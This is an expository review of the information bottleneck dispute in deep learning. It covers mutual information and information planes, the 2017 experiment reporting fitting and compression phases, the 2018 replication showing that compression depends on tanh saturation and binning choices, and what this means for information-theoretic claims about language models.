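# The information bottleneck dispute in deep learning and what it implies for claims of synergy and emergence in language models

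## Mutual information, the information bottleneck and the information plane

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is an attempt to use information theory to explain why neural networks give good answers on data outside their training set. A neural network turns an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the word "cat") through a series of layers. The theory concerns how much information each layer retains about the input and about the correct answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that the layers gain information about the answers in a first phase of training and lose information about the inputs in a second, much longer phase. They called this loss compression and believed it largely explains why networks do not simply memorise their examples.

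Other groups repeated the measurement and got different results depending on the type of network and the method used to estimate information from its activity. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed these studies and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one. The question remains open. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 binary networks, which avoid the worst measurement problems, and often found compression but no consistent relation between it and performance.

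Researchers now apply the same quantities to large language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports the two phases in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) describes middle layers rich in synergy, which is information that several components carry only jointly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that such claims should rest on measures of this kind. All of these measures start from mutual information, and the bottleneck dispute was largely about what happens when researchers try to measure it inside a network.

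### Layers and training

A layer is a row of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a fixed curve, called the activation function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Two activation functions matter here. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps any number to between −1 and 1 and flattens at both ends, so large positive sums come out close to 1 and large negative ones close to −1. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it flattens only on the negative side and has no upper limit.

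Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly changing every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent calculates each change from the entire training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch, which takes less computation but makes the changes noisier, because their direction varies slightly from batch to batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the 2017 networks were trained for about 10,000 epochs.

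Generalisation is the ability to give correct answers on examples not used in training. A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training labels but fails on new examples. Large networks overfit much less than their size suggests, and the bottleneck theory was an attempt to explain why.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about it in bits:

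H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Take a fair four-sided die. Each face has probability 1/4, so the entropy is 2 bits, and indeed two yes-or-no questions always settle the throw ("is it above 2?", "is it even?"). Now suppose someone looks at the die and reports only the parity, T. Two faces remain possible and 1 bit of uncertainty is left. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

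Here H(X|T) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the face also gives 1 bit of information about parity. Parity has an entropy of 1 bit, and seeing the face removes all of it. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. For example, parity gives no information about whether the face is above 2.

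Because mutual information is symmetric, I(X;T) can be written as H(T) − H(T|X). In a deterministic network the same input always gives the same activations, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). Measuring how much information a layer retains about its input therefore requires only the entropy of its activations, which is how Nothnagel and Geiger compute it. Calculating entropy requires probabilities, which are obvious for a die but unknown for photographs, so researchers must estimate them from samples.

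### Two properties

Mutual information does not change under invertible transformations. If the faces of the die were labelled 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead of 1 to 4, every quantity above would stay the same, because each new label corresponds to exactly one old label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose the measure partly because of this invariance, which gives two layers the same score if they draw the same distinctions between inputs, even if their individual units respond to quite different things.

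Mutual information does not depend on the distance between activations. If a layer gives the four faces activations a thousandth apart or a thousand apart, I(X;T) is 2 bits either way. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged this limitation. They pointed out that with a finite set of inputs, randomly shuffling the input patterns does not change the mutual information, so the measure cannot be used alone to distinguish a simple rule from a nearly random one. They addressed this by adding noise, making the labels probabilistic and less certain for inputs near the boundary between classes than for inputs far from it.

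The other property is the data processing inequality. If T₂ depends on the input only through T₁, then T₂ cannot carry more information about the input than T₁ does. Someone who hears only "odd" can calculate as long as they like and will not recover whether the die showed 1 or 3. In a network where each layer takes its input from the layer before, this gives two chains, with Y for the correct label and Ŷ for the network's prediction:

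I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Tₖ;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Tₖ) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

Both chains compare different layers at the same point in training. They don't limit how a single layer changes from one epoch to the next, so they neither imply nor rule out a compression phase.

They also depend on how the layers are connected. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, objects that residual connections, which carry activations past some layers and add them to those layers' output, break the chain. Whether they do depends on what counts as a layer. The inequality can fail for activations inside the bypassed layers, because those activations don't fully determine what comes later. It still holds for the sums before and after the bypass, because the later sum depends only on the earlier one. Language models use residual connections throughout,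 and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that such connections tend to inhibit compression.

The chains hold only for the true values of mutual information. Geiger cites a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the estimated I(X;T) of the fourth layer stayed above that of the third throughout training, which is impossible for the true values. The estimate came from binning, which replaces each activation with the interval it falls in, and a layer of two units has far fewer possible combinations of intervals than a layer of twelve.

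### From sufficient statistics to the bottleneck

What should a good layer retain? Statistics has an old answer. A summary S of the input is sufficient for Y if it preserves everything the input tells about Y, that is, if I(S;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself passes this test trivially, so sufficiency alone is not worth much. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be worked out from any other sufficient statistic. By the data processing inequality it then carries the least information about X, and finding it becomes an optimisation problem:

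minimise I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

If the label is the parity of the die, the full face is sufficient and the parity is minimal sufficient. Most real problems allow less lossless compression, because two inputs can be merged without losing information about the label only when they imply exactly the same label probabilities, and two photographs rarely do.

The information bottleneck relaxes the problem in two ways. The map from X to T may be random, described by probabilities p(t|x), and T need only preserve much of the information about Y, not all of it. Turning the constraint into a penalty gives the objective:

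minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The parameter β sets the maximum number of bits about the input that a representation can retain for each additional bit about the label without making the objective worse. At β = 0, label information has no weight, and mapping every input to a single point is optimal. As β grows towards infinity, the solution approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. β must exceed 1 for any representation to do better than a constant, which gives an objective of zero. This is because the data processing inequality makes I(T;Y) at most I(X;T), so the objective cannot be negative when β is 1 or below.

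The die makes this concrete. Let the label be parity and set β to 2.

| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The face | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether the face is above 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parity wins, and would win at any β above 1, because here the input settles the label completely. When the label is noisy, different values of β can select different compromises. The best p(t|x) then satisfies

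p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In words, inputs that imply similar labels share a code, and a larger β makes the method fussier about what counts as similar.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced the objective under this name, though they came to it from the theory of lossy compression and mentioned sufficient statistics only in passing. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the recording, so one can throw away most of the sound without losing a word, but only if something specifies that the words are what matters. In their method a second variable does this job. (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications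 in Machine Learning*, trace the same mathematical problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who wanted it for something else.)

Sixteen years later, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the idea to neural networks in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They proposed judging each layer by how close it comes to the best possible trade-off, and they argued that compression should help generalisation. If a representation takes K distinct values and the training set has n examples, the gap between the label information measured on those examples and the true value is at most of order K/√n, for a fixed number of classes. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each extra bit about the input doubles the bound, and keeping the bound constant then takes four times as much data. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization".

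That claim is stronger than the argument supports, because an upper bound on an error can be large while the error is small. Alomrani points to networks that are invertible by design, which lose no information about their inputs and still reach state-of-the-art accuracy.

### Reading an information plane

An information plane is a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a single point, and so is each row of the die table, with the face at (2, 1) and parity at (1, 1). Moving up means gaining information about the label, and moving right means gaining information about the input. "Compression", as the term is used throughout the dispute, means moving left, or losing information about the input. Going from the face to parity is a move straight left, so it loses information about the input but none about the label.

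No layer can lie above I(X;Y), to the right of H(X), or above the diagonal where input information and label information are equal. In the 2017 task, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs and a two-way label, H(X) was 12 bits and I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits. The bottleneck curve lies within these limits and shows the most label information attainable for each amount of input information. Conklin and colleagues call the horizontal axis "complexity" and the vertical axis "expressivity", and for simplicity they draw the diagonal instead of the curve.

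At any one epoch, the layers of a network form a path. The first layer sits nearest the top right, and the two chains imply that each deeper layer lies no further right and no higher than the one before it. Each layer also traces its own track over the epochs. The 2015 proposal was that the path of a well-trained network should lie near the curve. It made no prediction about phases of training, although Conklin and colleagues credit it with one. The claim that each layer's track goes first up and then left dates from 2017.

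Published information planes always plot estimates, which can be badly off even on the vertical axis, the easier one to measure. Geiger mentions a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy while the estimated label information in its last layer was about 1 bit. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and accuracy that high requires roughly 3 bits of label information.

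Nobody disputes that a good classifier has to end up high on the plane, since it can't predict labels accurately unless every layer on the way carries the label information. But the usual loss function only rewards correct labels and has no term for I(X;T), so a long drift to the left would need a separate cause. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought this cause was the noise of stochastic gradient descent.

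## The 2017 experiment that reported a fitting phase and a compression phase

To look for such a drift, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a problem small enough that they could list every possible input. This let them calculate probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. The only remaining approximation was sorting activations into bins.

### The task

Each input is a string of 12 binary digits. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, all equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. The digits stand for 12 points spread over a sphere, each either on or off. The label depends on a function f(x) that stays the same when the pattern is rotated around the sphere. If f(x) exceeds a threshold θ the label is 1, otherwise 0. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then softened this rule into a probability:

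p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ)))

They chose θ so that the two labels were about equally common and made the steepness γ high enough to keep I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. The label is therefore almost certain for most patterns and uncertain only near the threshold.

Rotations sort the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups, and all members of a group have the same label probabilities. A layer that recorded only the group would keep all the label information and need at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A network can therefore discard at least 6 bits of input information without losing any label information, which is much more than most real problems allow. The paper also reports that using rules without this symmetry made no difference.

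The experiment used softened labels because mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from a scrambled one. This softening adds noise to the labels but not to the network. The activations are still an exact function of the input, so the label noise does not limit I(X;T).

### The networks

The hidden units used tanh and the output units used a sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The loss had no term that rewarded compression or small weights.

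Anyone repeating the experiment will find two different sets of layer widths in the paper, 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 in the main text and 12-10-8-6-4-2-1 in a figure caption. The leading 12 is probably the input. If so, the caption's network has 282 connections, the number given in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017).

Users can set the batch size and learning rate in *IDNNs*, the Python library for the experiment, but its instructions don't list the default values. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the original code with 256 examples per batch and reproduced the published picture, so 256 is a reasonable batch size to start with.

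Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained each network for about 10,000 epochs. They did this 50 times, with new random weights and a new random training sample each time. They also varied the sample size, using 5%, 45% or 85% of the patterns (roughly 205, 1,843 or 3,482 examples).

### The measurement

At a given epoch, one feeds all 4,096 patterns through the network, including those it never trained on, and records the activations of each layer. One then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals. Two patterns land in the same cell if every unit in the layer puts both of them in the same interval. If cell t contains n(t) patterns, then

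I(X;T) = −Σ (n(t)/4096) log₂ (n(t)/4096)

This is 12 bits if every pattern has a cell to itself, and 6 bits if each occupied cell holds 64 patterns. For the label information, one averages p(y = 1 | x) over the patterns in each cell to get q(t), and calculates

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − Σ (n(t)/4096) h(q(t))

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. Because the sums run over all the patterns, I(T;Y) reflects performance on unseen inputs as well as on the training set. In this experiment it doubles as a measure of generalisation.

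Without the bins, two patterns would count as the same only if their activations matched to the last decimal place, and I(X;T) would stay at or near 12 bits throughout training. "Compression" here means that more patterns come to share cells a fifteenth of a unit wide.

### The results

Before training, the deeper layers carry little information about the label, I(T;Y), because each layer of random weights loses some of it. In the fitting phase, which lasts for the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rises in every layer while I(X;T) stays roughly level or increases slightly. In the compression phase, I(X;T) falls for the rest of training while I(T;Y) changes much less. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended up close together, so the authors averaged their paths.

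The compression phase is far longer than the fitting phase. In the abstract for a June 2017 talk at Berkeley, *A Deeper Understating of Deep Learning*, Tishby (2017) put compression at about 80% of training time. If compression starts near epoch 350 of 10,000, its share is closer to 96%, though the layers may have more or less stopped moving in the information plane for much of that time.

The fitting phase looked much the same whether networks were trained on 5% or 85% of the patterns. During compression, the networks trained on 85% mostly kept gaining information about the labels, while those trained on 5% lost much of it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this loss as overfitting that early stopping could avoid. They attributed it largely to compression itself, because the layers discarded relevant information along with the irrelevant as they simplified their representations.

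Compression helped the networks with 3,482 examples and hurt those with 205, so the amount of compression cannot by itself predict how well a network will do. This is awkward for a theory in which compression produces generalisation. It does not contradict the 2015 bound, which limits the gap between the label information measured on the training set and the true value, because a layer can have a small gap simply by carrying little label information.

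"Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" also compares networks with one to six hidden layers. The network with one hidden layer failed to capture a high amount of information about the label even after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the network with six had essentially all of it within about 400. Later layers compressed sooner than earlier ones, and a layer compressed faster when the layer before it had already compressed. Adding layers also adds weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size.

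### From gradient noise to compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the fall in input information using the gradients, the weight changes computed from each batch of examples. For every layer, they compared the average gradient with its variation from batch to batch. Near epoch 350, the variation overtook the average, at about the same time as the input information began to fall.

1. At first the average gradient is much larger than the variation, so the weights move steadily towards lower loss. This is the drift phase, and label information rises.
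2. Once the training error is small, the average gradient nearly vanishes and mostly noise remains. The weights now wander at random, though the loss still pushes them back whenever they stray somewhere that raises the error. This is the diffusion phase.
3. A Fokker–Planck equation, of the kind physicists use for a cloud of jostling particles, describes such a random walk. Given enough time, the weights spread out as widely as the limit on training error allows, which means that their distribution has the highest entropy it can have.
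4. This in turn maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known.
5. Since H(X) is fixed at 12 bits and I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), the information about the input falls to its minimum. When errors are small, holding the training error down amounts to holding I(T;Y) up, so the layers move left without dropping.

The last step is arithmetic. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is more asserted than derived. The entropy of the weights describes how much the networks would vary if the training were repeated many times. H(X|T) describes how many inputs look alike to a single network. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that there is no general reason for higher entropy in the weights to increase H(X|T).

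The coincidence near epoch 350 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any network that comes close to fitting its training data will have a small average gradient, so noise should start to dominate the gradient at about the end of fitting, whether or not it compresses anything. In the 5% condition, the training set had only 205 examples, which would fit into a single batch at the size Saxe and colleagues used (256), leaving no batch-to-batch noise in the gradients. If the original batches were that large, the networks with the least data compressed without the noise that was supposed to cause compression.

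The diffusion argument also offered a possible explanation for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's finding that deeper networks trained faster. Entropy gained by diffusion grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Several layers that each compress a little should therefore finish much sooner than one layer that does all the compression. If the time doubles with each bit, for example, one layer needs 64 units of time to lose 6 bits, while three layers that lose 2 bits each need 4 units apiece, or 12 in total. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw this as the main benefit of depth. They also suggested that if the second phase is only diffusion, a simpler random procedure might replace gradient descent there and save computation.

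### Four claims

People often accepted or rejected the 2017 theory as a whole, but it combines claims that can be true or false independently.

| Claim | Evidence offered in 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase | Averaged tracks of 50 small tanh networks, measured with 30 bins |
| Compression causes generalisation | The 2015 bound; label information mostly rose during compression with 85% of the patterns, but fell with 5% |
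| Gradient noise causes compression | The change in the gradients near epoch 350; the diffusion argument |
| Layers end up on or near the bottleneck curve | Comparison of trained layers with the bottleneck equations |

The evidence that gradient noise causes compression, and that compression improves generalisation, was observational. Testing these claims properly would mean removing the noise to see whether compression stopped, or finding networks that don't compress to see whether they generalise worse. Saxe and colleagues did both in 2018. If compression had another cause, such as the shape of the tanh function, tanh networks could still have a fitting phase and a compression phase, but the claim about gradient noise would be wrong.

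### How much does it mean to reach the bound?

In his Berkeley abstract, Tishby wrote that after training, every hidden layer lies on or very near the bottleneck curve. To check this, he and Shwartz-Ziv looked for the β at which each trained layer came closest to satisfying the bottleneck equation. They also described a trade-off in which early layers keep more label information and later layers give some of it up for more compression.

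Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that much of this no longer applies when the input fully determines the label. Most classification datasets meet this condition, if only because each image occurs once and has one label. In this case, the curve rises in a straight line along the diagonal until both quantities equal H(Y), then stays flat.

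The corner where the lines meet represents a perfect copy of the label with no other information. It is the best solution for every β above 1, which is why parity remained the best solution in the die example as β changed. Varying β is the usual way to trace the curve, but here it repeatedly finds this corner and misses the intermediate compromises.

The compromises may not be worth finding either. For example, a representation could contain the parity of the die half the time, at random, and be blank otherwise. It carries half a bit about the face and half a bit about the label, which puts it exactly on the curve, but we learn nothing about dice from it. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that every point on the sloping part has a trivial solution of this kind.

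They saw something similar in practice with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with an explicit penalty on the square of I(X;T), which does reach the points in between. One solution had three clusters, one for the digit 1, one for the digit 7, and one for the other eight digits. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently, and any split into groups of eight, one and one would have scored about the same.

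The claim about trained layers has a problem on the flat part of the curve. If a network makes no errors, its last layer must contain all the label information, H(Y), and by the data processing inequality so must every earlier layer. All the layers are then on the flat part. Later layers may compress more than earlier ones, but they lose no label information by doing so. Since the raw input is also on the flat part, a layer can lie exactly on the bottleneck curve without having compressed anything.

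The 2017 rule was noisy, so this does not apply to it exactly, as Kolchinsky and colleagues acknowledge. But they also showed that the same problems appear in approximate form when the labels are nearly deterministic. The 2017 labels were, since the input carried 0.99 bits of information about them out of a possible 1. A network that gave the likelier label for every pattern would disagree with the noisy labels at most 0.5% of the time. Fano's inequality, which limits how much information a predictor with a given error rate can be missing, then guarantees at least about 0.955 bits of label information in every layer. The curve that bounds this information never rises above 0.99 bits. So every layer of a network that had learned the rule would have label information within about 0.035 bits of the bound, whether or not the layer was compressed. Any larger drop from one layer to the next would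 mean that the network was getting some patterns wrong.

Fitting β to each layer is a stricter test than height alone. But the fitted values are hard to interpret, because in a nearly deterministic task a wide range of β gives almost the same point. This does not contradict the observation that layers move left. Kolchinsky and colleagues state explicitly that their argument neither proves nor disproves that gradient descent favours compression.

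### From a toy problem to a general theory

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought the two phases were probably a general property of stochastic gradient descent, but wrote that someone should check this on larger problems. They concluded that, if their findings hold for other networks and tasks, compression and convergence to the bound can explain the success of deep learning.

The preprint appeared in March 2017, and Tishby gave talks about it for much of the year. In August, a video of one he gave in Berlin circulated widely among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, emailed him after watching it. Quanta Magazine reported in September that Hinton called the talk "extremely interesting" and said he would have to listen to it another 10,000 times to really understand it. Alex Alemi of Google Research, who was already working on bottleneck methods for large networks, thought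 the idea could become very important. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that the idea "somehow smells right" as a general principle of learning.

By then Tishby had become much less cautious. He told Quanta that he and Shwartz-Ziv had trained much larger networks on MNIST, with about 330,000 connections, and had seen the same two phases with an even sharper transition between them. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," he said. The preprint did not include these experiments, so readers could not examine how he had measured information in them. Using 30 bins per unit and a complete list of inputs was no longer feasible for networks of that size.

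Wired reprinted the Quanta article. In October, insideHPC's *New Theory Unveils the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) repeated part of it almost word for word, including the qualification "at least in the cases they studied", alongside the Berlin video. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers on a widely read blog, wrote in November that the paper "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". The abstract for Tishby's lecture that month at the Technion in Israel, *Information Theory of Deep Learning* (2017), announced a "novel comprehensive theory" of large-scale learning with deep networks. He also gave an invited talk at a workshop of NIPS, the field's main conference, titled *How do the Deep Learning layers converge to the Information Bottleneck limit* (2017), which presupposes that the layers do converge to it.

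Some researchers had doubts from the start. Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn, called the work an important step but told Quanta that the two phases have no obvious counterpart in children, who can learn a new written character from a single example. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, said that researchers stop training some very large networks early, and that these networks seem to generalise well without a long compression phase. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe and his colleagues had analysed differed from standard architectures.

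## The 2018 replication with other activation functions, linear networks and full-batch training

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and six colleagues tested the 2017 claims. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 and updated it for a physics journal in 2019. Two of them, Kolchinsky and Tracey, also wrote the paper on deterministic labels. The team varied the activation function, the estimator, the amount of training data and the noise in training, and examined how compression and performance on new data changed. They concluded that none of the claims about two phases, generalisation and gradient noise holds in general.

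Part of their argument is that, in most deterministic networks, the true value of I(X;T) can't fall or change in any other informative way.

### Why the true value does not move

Suppose the input is a real number with a continuous distribution, such as a temperature, and a unit computes its tanh. Tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, so anyone who knew the activation exactly could work out the input exactly. The activation therefore provides an unlimited number of bits about the input, which means the mutual information between them is infinite.

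Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved a general version of this for deep networks in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. Their theorem requires an input distribution with a continuous part. It also requires an activation function that either has a positive slope everywhere, like tanh and the sigmoid, or changes distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope where ReLU is flat. Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero probability when weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The theorem does not cover plain ReLU, because a ReLU layer can map a whole range of inputs to exactly zero, and I(X;T) can then be finite.

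In practice, experiments use a finite list of N inputs and usually treat them as equally likely. I(X;T) is then log₂ N bits whenever all N inputs have different activations, however small the differences. Amjad and Geiger point out that this makes I(X;T) piecewise constant in the weights, so it changes only when two inputs with different activations get identical ones, or the reverse. Geiger adds that almost all weight matrices keep every input in a dataset distinct. This is why I(X;T) for the tanh layers in the 2017 task would stay at 12 bits without the bins. ReLU is again a partial exception, since two inputs that switch off every unit in a layer have identical activations there.

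Language models have the same property. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). This holds for random initial weights and after any finite number of gradient descent steps, with or without random batches. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not cover deliberately rounded activations. Where it applies, I(X;T) for N equally likely prompts is log₂ N throughout training, so a compression phase measured in a language model must also come from something other than a change in the true value.

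To get a finite number that changes during training, researchers have to blur the activations. They can sort them into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, or calculate the information as if each activation included random noise. Either way, the blur exists only in the analysis, and the next layer of the network receives the exact activations. This is another reason why estimates can violate the data processing inequality.

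Binning also caps the measured information at d log₂ m bits for a layer of d units with m bins each, because the layer has only mᵈ cells. For two units with 30 bins each, the cap is 9.8 bits, which is below the 12 bits the layer really has.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

After reproducing the 2017 picture with the original code, Saxe and colleagues kept the task and the layers but replaced tanh with ReLU in all hidden layers, leaving the sigmoid output layer unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they could not fix the range of the bins in advance. They trained the network first, then divided the range between the smallest and largest activations during training into 100 equal bins.

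Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the sigmoid output layer compressed. Both the tanh and ReLU networks performed well on test data.

Histograms of the activations explain the difference. In the tanh network, the activations of the last three layers gradually piled up in the top and bottom bins, near 1 and −1. In the ReLU network, a roughly constant share of activations stayed at zero while the rest spread over an increasingly wide range, which filled more bins and so raised the binned information.

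One could object that this procedure almost guarantees a rise. The largest activation of the whole run sets the range, so the small activations of the first epochs crowd into a few bins. Saxe and colleagues reply that their 100 bins give the same result as infinitely many bins of the same width, since the bins beyond the maximum stay empty. This is correct, but it doesn't address the objection, because the crowding comes from the width of the bins.

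Tanh networks have a similar problem in the early epochs. Nothnagel and Geiger noticed that I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch in the binary networks they plotted, whereas in binned tanh and ReLU networks it starts low and rises. They suggest that small initial weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins. A binary unit outputs 0 or 1 no matter how small its weighted sum is, so its activations don't crowd together. If they are right, the initial rise in binned information about the input is a product of the binning, as is the later fall.

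### Other estimators and other curves

A critic could still attribute the results to the toy task, the small network or the crude bins. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, report that Saxe and colleagues added two more estimators during peer review, after Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected to their measurements.

The first was a kernel density estimator. It treats each activation as a small Gaussian cloud of variance σ² and calculates how much the clouds overlap. With P inputs and hᵢ for the activations that input i produces, it gives an upper bound:

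I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

The only thing about the network that affects the formula is how far apart its activations are relative to σ. For two equally likely inputs and σ² = 0.1, the value used in the study, the bound is 0.99 bits if their activations are 1 apart and 0.04 bits if they are 0.1 apart. The true information is 1 bit in both cases because the activations still differ.

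Saxe and colleagues applied this estimator to the 2017 task and to larger networks trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. They kept the later layers narrow because the estimator is more accurate in low dimensions. They measured information on the 10,000 test images, for which the maximum is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The tanh layers compressed on both tasks and the ReLU layers did not, although compression on the 2017 task looked weaker than it had when information was estimated by binning. The MNIST results come from a single training run of each network because the calculation required a lot of computation.

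The other estimator, by Kraskov and colleagues, infers entropy from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbours. Its estimates, averaged over 50 repetitions of the 2017 task, again showed compression in several tanh layers and none in the ReLU layers.

They also tried two other activation functions. Softsign, x/(1+|x|), flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, and it produced modest compression. Softplus, ln(1+eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU and produced none. Since tanh had produced clear compression, the function that flattened faster also compressed more in these experiments. This pattern is not a general rule about activation functions, because later studies found ReLU networks that compress.

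### One neuron, worked through

To see how flattening produces compression, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to a single hidden unit. The input X is a standard Gaussian number, with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh, and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 sort the result. The binned information is the entropy of the bins:

I(X;T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w)

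Here bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of bin i, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The formula works backwards from the edges of a bin to the range of inputs that land in it.

The table gives the results for four weights. The last column uses ReLU instead of tanh, with bins of the same width that start at zero and extend as far up as needed.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins (tanh) | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) |
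| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.15 | 6.8 |

At w = 0.1, nearly all activations lie between −0.3 and 0.3, where tanh is almost a straight line, and most of the bins are empty. At w = 1, the activations spread almost evenly over the whole range, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. At w = 100, any input further than 0.017 from zero lands in one of the two end bins, so the binned activation gives little more than the input's sign, which is 1 bit of information.

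With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always shares the zero bin. The other half spreads out in proportion to the weight w, so once w is large, each doubling of w adds about half a bit, without limit.

For every weight in the table, the tanh unit's activation is an invertible function of the input, and the true information is infinite. But training this unit from a small weight to a large one would still make the binned information rise and then fall.

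Real tanh networks go through this change when they learn nonlinear functions. When the weights are small, every unit operates in the nearly linear part of its curve, so the whole network can compute only a nearly linear function. To learn anything more complicated, the network must increase its weights until some units reach the curved parts. Saxe and colleagues measured the size of the weights in their networks and found that it grew during training with both tanh and ReLU.

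Saturation could also explain why training slows down during compression, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed to slow diffusion. Where tanh is flat, a change in the weights barely changes the activation, so the gradient that passes back through the unit is close to zero, and a saturated network learns slowly even without diffusion.

### Keeping the network and changing the blur

Saxe and colleagues showed that changing the bins can remove compression without any change to the network. They spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum that enters tanh. In terms of activations, these bins are wide near zero and extremely narrow near −1 and 1, so they can still separate inputs that saturate the unit. In the one-neuron model, the information then kept rising as the weight grew. In the full tanh network, trained as before, most layers no longer compressed.

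They also used the finest bins possible on a computer, one for each number it can represent. A single-precision number has about 2³² possible values, compared with the 30 to 100 bins of the other measurements. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training, as theory predicts. Only the last and smallest tanh layers lost some information, near the very end. The loss was real because, in single precision, the tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1.

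None of these choices is obviously right. The network does not use bins, so nothing in its operation favours any particular spacing, including the seemingly natural choice of equal widths in the activation. Saxe and colleagues compare choosing bins to choosing what type of noise to add.

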